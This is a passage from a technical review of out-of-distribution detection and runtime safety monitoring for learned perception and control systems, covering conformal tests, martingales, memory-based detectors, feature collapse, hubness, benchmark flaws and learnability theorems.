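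Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. An engineer has just one set, and its false-alarm rate may be higher than α. With 99 independent calibration inputs and α = 5%, about one engineer in ten would have a true false-alarm rate above 8%, while with 999 inputs practically none would. They construct more cautious p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, though these can catch fewer outliers.

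The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of alarms that are false (the false discovery rate), which neither kind of p-value does on its own. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, where α is the largest acceptable share of false alarms, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that for conformal p-values this keeps the expected share of false alarms below α, again on average over calibration sets. In a demonstration on space-shuttle records with α set to 20%, Hennhöfer and colleagues found that 18% of the alarms were false and that the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

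The procedure can't make a weak score informative. In the example with a million inputs, suppose there are 9,999 calibration scores and the target is again 20%. For the procedure to flag anything at the smallest possible p-value, at least 500 inputs must score above every calibration input. According to the last row of the table, only about 137 would, and looser thresholds fall further short, so the procedure would raise no alarms.

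### Inputs that arrive in sequence

Successive camera pictures are not exchangeable, because each resembles the one before it. If a rare but normal scene lasts ten seconds, a camera taking 20 pictures a second may produce 200 false alarms in a row. Ten thousand calibration pictures from ten drives may contain little more information than ten independent examples. When Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) calibrated two of the methods in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, they took one randomly chosen moment from each recorded run to keep the samples independent. This uses less of the data but makes the calibration more reliable.

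A distribution shift also breaks exchangeability, since later inputs differ systematically from earlier ones. One could test for a shift by combining the p-values of a whole batch. Fisher's method does this by adding their logarithms, but it assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values are not, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to have low scores, every p-value in the batch comes out too small. Bates and colleagues calculate that when the batch and the calibration set are both large and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. Adjusting the test's threshold corrects this.

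### Martingale tests

A conformal test martingale updates its evidence after every input, whereas a batch test has to wait for a full batch. It computes a p-value for each input by comparing the input's score with those of earlier inputs, breaking ties at random. As long as the inputs are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the martingale as gambling against the hypothesis that the p-values are uniform. *Testing exchangeability with martingale for change-point detection* (2018) gives the distance to the nearest other input as one possible score, so a retrieval-based detector can supply the scores.

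The test starts with a capital of M₀ = 1 and updates it by the rule

Mₙ = Mₙ₋₁ · f(pₙ),

where f is never negative and has an average of 1 between 0 and 1. One suitable function is f(p) = 1/(2√p), which increases the capital when p is below 0.25 and reduces it when p is above 0.25.

Suppose that after nightfall every picture has a p-value of 0.1. None would raise an alarm at the 5% level, but each multiplies the capital by 1.58, so the capital passes 100 after 11 pictures. A single very strange picture with a p-value of 0.001 multiplies it by only 15.8. The test therefore responds to many slightly unusual inputs but not to a single very strange one, such as a truck full of traffic lights.

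A threshold on the capital also limits false alarms. If the inputs are exchangeable, the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1. Suppose the test stops when the capital reaches C, which happens with probability q. The expected capital is then at least qC, so q can't be more than 1/C. With a threshold of 100, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the stream runs.

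However, the capital usually shrinks while conditions are normal. With this f, it typically falls by about 18% per input, to around four billionths after 100 inputs. The night pictures then need 53 steps, instead of 11, to raise it above 100. The test can reset the capital to 1 whenever it drops below 1, as in the classical CUSUM method. But each reset gives the test another chance of a false alarm, so the 1% bound no longer covers the whole stream. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that CUSUM itself makes strong assumptions about the data before and after the change.

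On raw video, a martingale test may raise an alarm even without a shift, because neighbouring frames are not exchangeable. It may also respond to harmless changes. *WATCH* (2025) proposes a weighted version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful changes, including changes to the correct answer for a given input. A store of normal inputs can't reveal a change to the correct answer. For example, if the authorities gave an existing road sign a new meaning, pictures of it would match the store as well as before.

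### Tests on a simulated aircraft and a laboratory robot

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares conformal martingales with a test based on a small neural network that predicts which of two inputs is more recent. Without a shift, the network can do no better than chance. Each correct prediction multiplies the capital by 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. With a threshold of 100, the test therefore needs at least 13 correct predictions to raise an alarm.

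One experiment used a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, and added either increasing noise to the pictures or pictures from an unfamiliar airport. Another used a real robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table. Its camera noise was also artificial, and its new environment was a different starting position. The conformal martingale used nearest-neighbour distance as its score, except in the airport test, where it used a ratio score. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm.

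| System | Change | Recency network | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aircraft | Camera noise | 14.92 | 38.10 |
| Simulated aircraft | New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 |
| Laboratory robot | Camera noise | 23.45 | 31.9 |
| Laboratory robot | New starting position | 18.20 | 58.3 |

Both tests detected the changes, and neither raised an alarm when there was no shift. Distance to earlier inputs therefore contained evidence of the shift, but the trained network detected it faster. On the simulated camera noise, the network needed an average of 14.92 steps, close to the minimum of 13. Hindy and colleagues stress that these tests do not replace alarms for individual inputs. A dangerous anomaly requires a response during the same run, while a shift calls for repairs or retraining before later runs.

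### Stored scenes in a driving simulator and on a racing car

Counting alarms over a short window is a simpler way to combine evidence. In *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2022) built such a detector from a small set of training images, which they call memories. It compares images directly, without an encoder, using a modified structural similarity index that measures differences in brightness, contrast and pattern in small parts of the image.

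The method chooses the memories as follows:

1. It picks a training picture at random and makes it a memory.
2. It sets aside every picture within a distance d of that memory.
3. It repeats this with the remaining pictures until none is left.
4. It tries swapping memories for other training pictures, and keeps a swap if it reduces the total distance from the training pictures to their nearest memories.

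The detector uses the memories nearest to a new picture to estimate the density of normal data around it. Each memory counts in proportion to the number of training pictures it represents. The detector flags the picture if the density is too low, and raises an alarm if it has flagged at least τ of the last W pictures. Requiring five flags in a row would cut a 5% false-alarm rate to about one in three million if the errors were independent, but errors in video are not independent, so the real benefit is much smaller.

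The detector can also skip some comparisons by using a table of the distances between memories. If a picture is 0.1 from one memory, and that memory is 0.6 from another, the picture must be at least 0.5 from the second, so the second can't be the nearest.

The main test used the CARLA driving simulator and an emergency braking system trained on daytime scenes with light rain and other cars ahead. Yang and colleagues reduced 4,488 training pictures to 145 memories with d = 0.2, and to 36 with d = 0.3. The counts below are numbers of whole drives, and ranges cover the results for two window lengths.

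| | 145 memories | 36 memories |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on normal drives | 0 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Heavy rain missed | 2 of 74 | 0 to 1 of 74 |
| Night missed | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Fog missed | 0 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Bicycle ahead missed | 0 of 27 | 2 of 27 |
| Time per picture | 20 to 21 ms | about 6 ms |

All 27 bicycle drives ended in a crash, because the braking system had not been trained on bicycles. With 145 memories, the alarm came before the crash every time. The average delay was under half a window for heavy rain but between 5 and 11 windows for fog, which thickened gradually. The detector also kept up with the camera, which took a picture every 50 milliseconds.

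These error rates are probably optimistic. Yang and colleagues chose the settings by experiment and reported some of the best performers. They also had only 26 normal drives, and a detector that raises a false alarm on one drive in ten would still have a 6% chance of raising none in 26.

Another simulated test used lines painted on the road to make a car steer off course. The detector raised an alarm before every crash, an average of 5 to 16 frames ahead, and 7% to 12% of its alarms were not followed by a crash. The lines were designed to mislead only the driving network, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to evade it.

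In the racing-car test, Yang and colleagues ran the detector on logs of earlier real runs to see whether it would have predicted the crashes. The small car steered with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, and shiny walls sometimes reflected a beam away so that an obstacle seemed to vanish. The store held only simulated scans without such reflections. The best setting predicted 82.14% of the crashes, about 10 time steps ahead, in runs of roughly 70 steps. The reported percentages are consistent with 56 crashes, of which the detector predicted 46, missed 5 entirely and apparently flagged 5 too late. Of its 66 alarms, 15 were not followed by a crash. This is much weaker than its performance in CARLA, although a crash is harder to predict than a change of weather is to detect.

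### Predicting danger instead of novelty

Many unfamiliar inputs are harmless, like the keyboard in the drone test. In Lin and colleagues' simulation of a cart that balances a pole, some changes to the pole's properties made the motion very unlike the training data, but the controller still kept the pole upright.

Their monitor therefore predicts danger directly. It forecasts a vehicle's path for the next five steps and calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest distance to an obstacle minus the required minimum. It raises an alarm if the margin is smaller than an allowance for forecasting errors. A method called adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the allowance in use by changing an error level δₜ:

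δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the target error rate of 10%, γ is 0.005, and eₜ is 1 if the latest known forecast error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. δₜ falls by 0.0045 when eₜ is 1, which tends to widen the allowance, and rises by 0.0005 when eₜ is 0. These changes balance when one forecast error in ten exceeds the allowance.

This works for any sequence of inputs, including dependent and OOD ones, but it guarantees only the average error rate over a long time. With these settings, the error rate after T steps is within 181/T of the target. The simulated racing runs lasted at most 200 steps, so the bound allows any error rate in a single run. It narrows to one percentage point only after 18,100 steps.

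In the racing simulation, Lin and colleagues removed five of the car's 21 laser beams. The adaptive monitor predicted 56% of the safety violations, no more than a monitor with a fixed allowance. It improved only after relearning, in which it grouped the saved situations it had forecast badly by similarity and trained an additional forecasting model for each group. It kept the old models and used whichever model, old or new, best matched the current situation. Relearning raised the share of violations it predicted to 94%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. With strong noise instead of missing beams, relearning raised the share of correct alarms from 61% to 79%. These results all come from simulations in which the monitor had the exact positions of the car and every obstacle.

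### When to add, forget or relearn

Engineers can extend a retrieval-based detector to new conditions by adding keys, without training, but the wrong keys are just as easy to add. If the detector automatically stores each input it flags, and its score is the distance to the tenth-nearest key, ten similar pictures are enough to make a new object familiar, which takes half a second at 20 pictures a second. Storing only inputs that pass is safer, but the boundary can still expand gradually as each new key lets slightly stranger inputs pass, and an attacker can exploit either rule.

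The response should depend on the cause of the shift. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts and mismatched temperature units as possible causes, along with real changes such as heavier fog than the designers expected. Adding keys makes sense for the fog if the rest of the system can handle fog that heavy, but it would only hide the fault in a blurred camera.

Hindy and colleagues compared replacing the camera with retraining on recent pictures in their aircraft simulation. Before any shift, the mean squared error of the aircraft's position and heading estimates was 0.17. Camera noise raised it to 0.885. Replacing the camera brought it back to 0.175, while retraining reduced it only to 0.428. At the new airport, retraining reduced the error from 0.771 to 0.225, while replacing the camera reduced it only to 0.759. They distinguished camera noise from a new airport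 by monitoring the camera pictures and the position estimates separately and noting which monitor raised an alarm first.

Deleting keys by age involves a similar trade-off. It removes outdated conditions, but a store that covers only the last month will have no examples of snow when winter returns. After any change to the store, engineers should reset the threshold on fresh held-out data. If they keep the old threshold, adding keys tends to cause more missed novelties, and deleting keys tends to cause more false alarms.

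### A store of likely OOD inputs

An ordinary store contains no information about OOD inputs, so Sun and colleagues had to assume that these inputs are spread evenly. *OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) collects this information during use, keeping its ID keys fixed and adding a second, changing store for inputs that are probably OOD. Its novelty score is the input's similarity to the fifth-nearest OOD key minus its similarity to the k-th nearest ID key.

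Suppose two inputs both have a similarity of 0.6 to the ID keys, so an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector gives them the same score. If one has a similarity of 0.9 to the OOD keys and the other 0.2, their new scores are 0.3 and −0.4.

The second store is mainly a queue of fixed size. When it is full, a new input enters only if it is further from the ID keys than the least novel input in the queue, which it then replaces. The detector initially fills the queue with crops of training images that the classifier recognises poorly. The table compares FPR95 for this method and ordinary nearest neighbours on standard image collections.

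| Normal data | Near-OOD, nearest neighbour | Near-OOD, OODD | Far-OOD, nearest neighbour | Far-OOD, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.01% | 36.01% | 24.27% | 17.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.22% | 56.98% | 53.65% | 24.74% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 60.18% | 53.70% | 27.27% | 20.89% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 70.87% | 71.41% | 34.13% | 27.63% |

The method improved far-OOD detection on every collection but made near-OOD detection slightly worse on two of the four. This is to be expected, because a queue filled by distance mostly collects inputs that were already easy to recognise as novel.

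How well the queue works also depends on how common OOD inputs are. Yang, Zhu and colleagues found that an oversized queue fills up with ID inputs and detects less. In the earlier example, only 1,000 of the million inputs are OOD, and even all of them would fill less than half of the 2,048 places used for ImageNet. If the scores followed the normal curves assumed in that example, only about 170 OOD inputs would end up in the queue. Most of its keys would be unusual ID inputs, and similar ID inputs would get higher novelty scores. The scores also change as the queue changes, so a threshold set before deployment no longer guarantees a particular false-alarm rate.

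Another experiment changed the kind of OOD input over time, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data. Without the queue, the detector missed 51.75% of pictures of house numbers. With the queue, it missed 8.12% when house numbers came first, but about 18% when they followed other OOD collections. The queue drops inputs only when more novel ones arrive, regardless of age, so earlier kinds of OOD input can keep later ones out. The normal data stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether the detector can follow a change in normal conditions.

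## How reliable the signal is without an attacker

Distance in feature space indicates novelty only if the encoder places novel inputs away from normal ones. Developers usually train the encoder for a different task, such as telling known classes apart, and the features that suit that task may not separate novel inputs from normal ones.

### When the encoder discards what is new

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two road signs, and two numbers describe each picture. The shape s is 1 for an octagon and 0 for a triangle, and the colour c is 1 for red and 0 for green. All the training pictures are red. The classifier can label them all correctly from s alone, so training doesn't require the encoder to keep c. If the encoder outputs only s, a green octagon gets the same feature as a red one, which is called feature collapse.

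The encoder turns each picture into a feature vector, and every later step uses only that vector. If two pictures have the same vector, any hash function gives them the same code, and they are at the same distance from every stored key, so they get the same score. No threshold can then flag one and pass the other, even with more keys or longer codes.

Partial collapse also limits every detector. Let δ be the total variation distance between the feature distributions of ID and OOD inputs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For any region of feature space, the fraction of OOD inputs that fall in it can exceed the fraction of ID inputs that do by at most δ. If δ is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of ID inputs can therefore catch at most 25% of OOD inputs.

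Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, showed that distance-based detection can fail almost completely on real photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance, and in a plot of the two main directions of feature space, the dogs almost entirely overlapped with the cats. Training a network to tell cats from trucks evidently doesn't guarantee that its features will also separate cats from dogs.

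Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove that an ideally compressed classifier can even lose the difference between two entirely different kinds of picture. Their theorem splits an input x into two independent parts: domain features x_d, which show what kind of picture it is (an X-ray, for example), and class features x_y. All training data come from one domain. Suppose the representation z keeps all the information in x about the class label y, and minimises

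I(x; z) − β·I(z; y),

where I is mutual information and β sets the balance between compression and usefulness. Then I(x_d; z) = 0, which means that z contains no information about the domain.

The experiments show a large loss, although real networks do not compress this thoroughly and the experiments do not measure the mutual information directly. Yang, Kar and colleagues used 11 datasets that each cover a single domain, such as satellite images, playing cards or colon tissue. They trained classifiers on about two thirds of the classes in each dataset and used images from the remaining classes as near-OOD inputs. The far-OOD images came from other domains, including handwritten digits and house numbers. The table gives the average AUROC over ten of the datasets.

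| Detector and features | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, DINOv2 without further training | 65.1% | 99.6% |
| Nearest neighbour, ResNet-50 trained on the dataset | 76.1% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis, same ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 94.4% |
| MSP, same ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 87.4% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbour on ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 99.2% |

DINOv2 is a vision network trained on a large and varied collection of images. It recognised images from other domains almost perfectly but did poorly on new classes. The specialised classifier did better on new classes but worse on other domains. The detector in the last row uses two stores. It first flags images far from all training images in DINOv2's feature space, then checks the rest with the classifier's features. This recovers most of the lost performance on far-OOD inputs but does not help with near-OOD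 ones.

The classifier for colon tissue had trouble even with digits. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the digits, the nearest-neighbour detector raised false alarms on 26.7% of the tissue images. For chest X-rays, the figure was 12.4%. Adding the filter reduced these figures to 0.3% and 0.2%. (The paper labels them FPR@95, but apparently counts false alarms at a fixed detection rate, the reverse of FPR95 as defined earlier.)

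The filter worked badly on the eleventh dataset, a collection of rocks. The filter sets its threshold at the distance that 99% of the training images fall within, and a few odd images, such as one of a marble countertop, made this distance very large. Lowering the percentage to 98% cut the false-alarm rate on the same measure from 52.5% to 27.9%.

### Harmless changes that look new

The opposite failure occurs when the encoder keeps differences that do not matter. If the encoder in the road-sign example also outputs brightness as a third number, 1 by day and 0 at night, the stored sign, a red octagon by day, has the vector (1, 1, 1). The same sign at night has (1, 1, 0), and a green octagon by day has (1, 0, 1). Both are at a distance of 1 from the stored sign, so a detector that flags the green octagon also falsely flags the red one at night.

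Nightfall is a covariate shift, which Hodge and colleagues define as a change in the distribution of inputs without a change in the probability of each label for a given input. Unfamiliar backgrounds cause the same problem, as they did for the CLIP version of the robot monitor on ordinary streets missing from its store.

A familiar background can also hide something new. If an encoder mostly represents the background, an unfamiliar animal in a familiar meadow gets a vector close to those of stored meadow images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports such a case, in which a detector that used a frozen, pretrained network had an FPR95 of 1.09% on images from other domains but 81.21% on new classes from the same domain. The paper's explanation is that the new classes share the training data's visual style and were recorded in the same way.

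Engineers could reduce both problems by giving less weight to irrelevant features, but which features are irrelevant depends on the novel inputs. Li and colleagues tested this by using the OOD images themselves to choose the most useful directions in feature space. On four ImageNet networks, keeping only those directions raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the 32 directions that worked best for one OOD collection made detection worse on two others.

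Detecting changes also conflicts with coping with them. Designers want a classifier to give the same answer when an object moves across the picture or the light changes, so they build and train it to ignore such differences. Outlier exposure instead trains the network to be uncertain about a sample of OOD images. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved the detection of new classes in most tests, but accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by over 10%.

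### Novelty and error

"Unlike the training data" and "the model will be wrong" are different properties, and all four combinations occur.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary stop sign | A sign in the training data that the network never learned |
| Unfamiliar input | A stop sign in unusually thick fog, still legible | A foreign sign with no matching class |

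Hodge and colleagues give the example of a familiar input that the model gets wrong, and they attribute such gaps to the model or its training instead of the data. A nearest-neighbour detector does not flag a new copy of a misclassified training image if the image is in the store, because the distance between them is zero. Cheng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by storing activation patterns only from training images that the network classified correctly.

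In their test on handwritten digits with γ = 0, the network misclassified 82 of the 766 images with unfamiliar patterns (10.7%) and 37 of the other 9,234 (0.4%). Errors were therefore about 27 times as common among images with unfamiliar patterns. Yet the network classified about nine in ten of the flagged images correctly, and almost a third of its errors were on images with familiar patterns. The test used only ID images and one small network, so the ratio may be very different elsewhere.

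Clearly unusual inputs vary in how much harm they do. Inception-v3 nearly always misclassified objects in strange poses, while the controller in Lin and colleagues' simulation still kept an altered pole upright.

A model can still answer correctly when a detector misses an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained BART, a language model, on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on MultiNLI was 96.3%. Confidence-based detectors passed more than 95% of the examples from another dataset, SNLI, as familiar. SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have answered many of these examples correctly, and the miss rate alone doesn't show how many wrong answers got through.

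Confidence-based detectors also struggle because a model can be uncertain about an ordinary input. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes. When Li and colleagues compared just these photographs with OOD images, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. Low confidence on such photographs may be a useful warning of a wrong label, but it is poor evidence of novelty. Adding MSP, a confidence score, to the distance-based Mahalanobis score improved detection of textures for some networks, but had no clear advantage on two other collections.

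### Near-OOD inputs

Sun and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 detector missed novel images more than three times as often when they came from CIFAR-100 as it did on the usual tests. Either the encoder had lost the information that distinguishes these images from familiar ones, or the features still contained it and the distance score failed to use it. Researchers can tell which by training a classifier on the features, using labelled examples of both familiar and novel inputs. A real detector has no such labels, so this classifier, called an oracle, only shows what information the features contain.

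*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) made this comparison with a text classifier trained on newsgroup messages, using messages from a Macintosh hardware group as the novel inputs. The detectors had AUROCs between 51% and 60%, while a linear oracle reached 88.2%. The oracle used 77 measurements of how the network's output changes when some of its attention heads stop contributing, so the network contained much of the information needed to recognize the novel messages. Across 19 settings with documents, text and images, the oracle's AUROC was between 87% and 100%, and no detector without OOD labels matched it.

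Li and colleagues found both kinds of loss on ImageNet. They tested 12 networks of different sizes on ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes chosen to avoid differences in style. Larger networks and more varied pretraining improved the features, but only slowly. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect, and the best detector scored below the oracle. Because the oracle is linear, a nonlinear detector such as a nearest-neighbour score could in principle find a difference that the oracle misses, so the paper goes too far in calling the oracle's shortfall irreducible.

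### Keys that match too many inputs

A high-dimensional store can also contain a few keys that are among the nearest neighbours of very many inputs. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) defines the k-occurrence of a point x as

O_k(x) = |{y : x is among the k nearest neighbours of y}|.

The number of times a point appears among other points' k nearest neighbours always averages k over a dataset, because every point has k neighbours. In data with many dimensions, however, the counts become very uneven. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for this problem, calls points that appear unusually often "hubs" and points that never appear "antihubs".

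A calculation with random data shows how hubs arise. Suppose each stored key has 1,024 features that vary independently around 0 with variance 1. The squared length of a key is then about 1,024, and roughly one key in a hundred has a squared length below 919. For a key with a squared length of 919, the squared distance to every input is about 105 less than average. Among keys of equal length, the squared distance to a given input varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 64, so the short key is closer to every input by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

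*GICDM* (2026) measured hubs in the features of several image encoders. DINOv2 had the fewest, but even there the most frequent 1% of ImageNet points appeared among other points' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as average (over 20 times each instead of 5). Ten per cent of the points never appeared. Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of points would never appear.

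A hub that is close to novel inputs can make them look familiar, and a corrupted picture that is a hub affects many decisions. Using a larger k reduces the dependence on any one key. Normalisation removes differences in length, though keys near the average direction of the data may still become hubs. Deleting antihubs would save memory but could remove the only keys for a rare kind of normal input.

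Hubs cause a different problem for detectors that count how often a point is a neighbour of others and flag points with low counts. *CFOF* (2019) explains that most points in a high-dimensional dataset then become outliers with identical scores. For detectors based on the distance to the k-th key, the size of the hubs' effect is less clear. The measurements in *GICDM* concern the evaluation of image generators, so they show that hubs exist in commonly used features but not how many novelties a detector misses because of them.

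### Benchmarks

Researchers often compare detectors on OpenOOD, which standardises the test images and whose version 1.5 appeared in 2023. Pasarkar and Dieng followed its ImageNet setup, with SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD collections and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD ones. As in OpenOOD, they tuned most detectors on ID images mixed with random noise images. This avoids tuning on the test data, but the best settings for detecting noise may not be the best for detecting an unfamiliar bird.

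According to Balachandran, a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that some older, widely used out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets for ImageNet wrongly include objects from ImageNet's own classes, in some cases in more than half of the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO as a replacement and checked its images by hand.

If half of a supposed OOD collection is really ID, even a perfect detector has a measured FPR95 of 47.5%, because it catches all the truly novel images but passes 95% of the others. Its AUROC is 75%, because it ranks ID images against one another no better than chance. A worse detector that flags ordinary objects in an unusual style could score better.

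Balachandran found a different error in his own test on scanned documents. He had labelled memos as OOD, but the classifier had trained on memos and the detectors' reference data included them, so the detectors correctly treated them as familiar. The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 63.4%, and the detector he was testing scored 32.6%, well below chance. When he removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the figures rose to 92.4% and 91.1%.

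He proposes a test for this mistake, which flags a set-up when an oracle separates the supposed OOD class almost perfectly but every detector has an AUROC below 65%. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors and raised one false alarm in 32 correct set-ups. Across 24 pairs of standard datasets and networks, it flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the novel data, which is difficult but not faulty. The usual benchmarks therefore seem free of this error, although the only evidence is one researcher's preprint.

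Even with clean data, no detector is best on every dataset. In the single-domain experiments of Yang, Kar and colleagues, nearest neighbours beat MSP on one dataset and lost to it on another, with the same type of network. When 95% of the novel images were caught, nearest neighbours raised false alarms on 40.0% of normal images for new classes of colon tissue, compared with 59.1% for MSP. For new classes of satellite image, the rates were 48.4% for nearest neighbours and 41.3% for MSP.

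The model's architecture also affects reliability. Li and colleagues tested two refinements of the Mahalanobis detector, the relative version and ViM, which adds information from the logits. They found that these improved results on ResNets but made little difference or worsened results on vision transformers. Better pretraining generally helps but has not solved the hardest tests. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, for example, every detector missed most of the novel images even with DINOv3-7B.

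### What the learnability theorems rule out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extension of their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when it is possible to learn to detect OOD inputs from ID examples alone. A domain is an ID distribution and an OOD distribution mixed in some proportion. A learning algorithm chooses from a fixed set of decision rules, H. Detection is learnable for a class of domains if some algorithm's expected error after n examples exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows and is the same for every domain in the class.

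Detection is not learnable if the class includes all domains and H contains at least two rules that disagree about which inputs are OOD, because ID and OOD inputs can overlap. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD inputs between 1 and 3, so half of each kind falls between 1 and 2. If 10% of all inputs are OOD, passing everything in this interval causes an error rate of 5%, while flagging it causes 45%. If 90% are OOD, the figures are reversed. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose well in both.

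Excluding overlap isn't enough. Detection is still not learnable for the class of all domains without overlap if three conditions hold:

1. For every possible input, at least one rule in H labels it OOD.
2. When the rules distinguish only ID from OOD, their VC dimension is finite. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way.)
3. There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a rule in H can label ID.

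Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC. Here H is a set of ranking functions, and for any input, at least one of them must rank it as less likely to be in-distribution than every other input. Detection is then not learnable if the functions' pairwise comparisons have finite VC dimension d and there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs.

For fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all domains without overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 10^7398 possible values, so a guarantee that depends on finiteness is of little use for a store of a million images.

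The positive results require further restrictions on the domains. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each ID distribution and any ε > 0, a single rule in H comes within ε of the lowest possible error both on ID inputs and on OOD inputs, for every OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

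Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result before finding a way around it. They allow any decision rule and let the required number of examples depend on the domain (non-uniform learnability). Detection is still not learnable across all domains where in-distribution and OOD inputs don't overlap, because many different domains could have produced the same stored examples. If a share α of inputs is OOD, every algorithm has an expected error of at least α(1 − α) in at least one such domain. With α = 10%, this bound is 9%, barely below the 10% error of a detector that accepts every input.

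If ID and OOD inputs are always more than a known distance τ apart, a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ never misses an OOD input. It flags any input farther than τ from its nearest stored example, and its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the store grows. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no single store size is enough for all ID distributions, unless the region containing the ID data also has a known maximum diameter.

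This size can be enormous. If the normal features lie in a cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.5, we can divide the cube into M cells so small that any two points in a cell are at most 0.5 apart. An ID input can cause a false alarm only if its cell contains no key. With n keys, the expected share of ID inputs in such cells is at most M/(en), where e is about 2.718. In two dimensions, 9 cells and 67 keys are enough to guarantee an average false-alarm rate of at most 5%. In ten dimensions, the same argument requires 282 million cells and about 2.1 billion keys. Real data usually fill much less of the space, so a smaller store may work well, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

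Near-OOD detection is also possible in some cases without a fixed gap. Garov and Chaudhuri show that it is non-uniformly learnable if the distributions do not overlap and the density f of one of them changes gradually, meaning that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ.

All these guarantees apply to distances in the detector's feature space. If the encoder maps an OOD input to the same vector as a normal one, the distance between them is zero, however different the original images were.

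### The "wrong questions" criticism

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach is misconceived. A distance score measures how atypical an input's features are, and a confidence score measures how uncertain the model is about the label. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution, which also depends on where OOD inputs lie. This is why Sun and colleagues had to assume that OOD inputs are evenly spread.

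In one of their examples, which has a single feature, ID inputs are normally distributed around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that scores inputs by their distance from 0, the true centre of the ID data, has an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the centre to −1 describes the ID data less accurately but raises the AUROC to 91.9%, because inputs below 0 are almost never OOD. If the OOD inputs were around −2 instead, moving the centre to −1 would make detection worse. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect in ResNet-50's ImageNet features, where replacing the measured covariance step by step with a cruder one steadily improved detection.

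One remedy is to train the model with an extra class for everything else, but this helps only if the examples of that class resemble the novel inputs the system will meet. One classifier for keyboards and porcupines used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have favourable properties that the worst cases lack, such as a gap between familiar and novel inputs. The near-perfect separation of other domains with DINOv2 features fits this explanation. Balachandran adds that some apparent failures come from faulty tests and disappear when the tests are corrected. Neither point changes the result for the detector that cannot tell dogs from cats.

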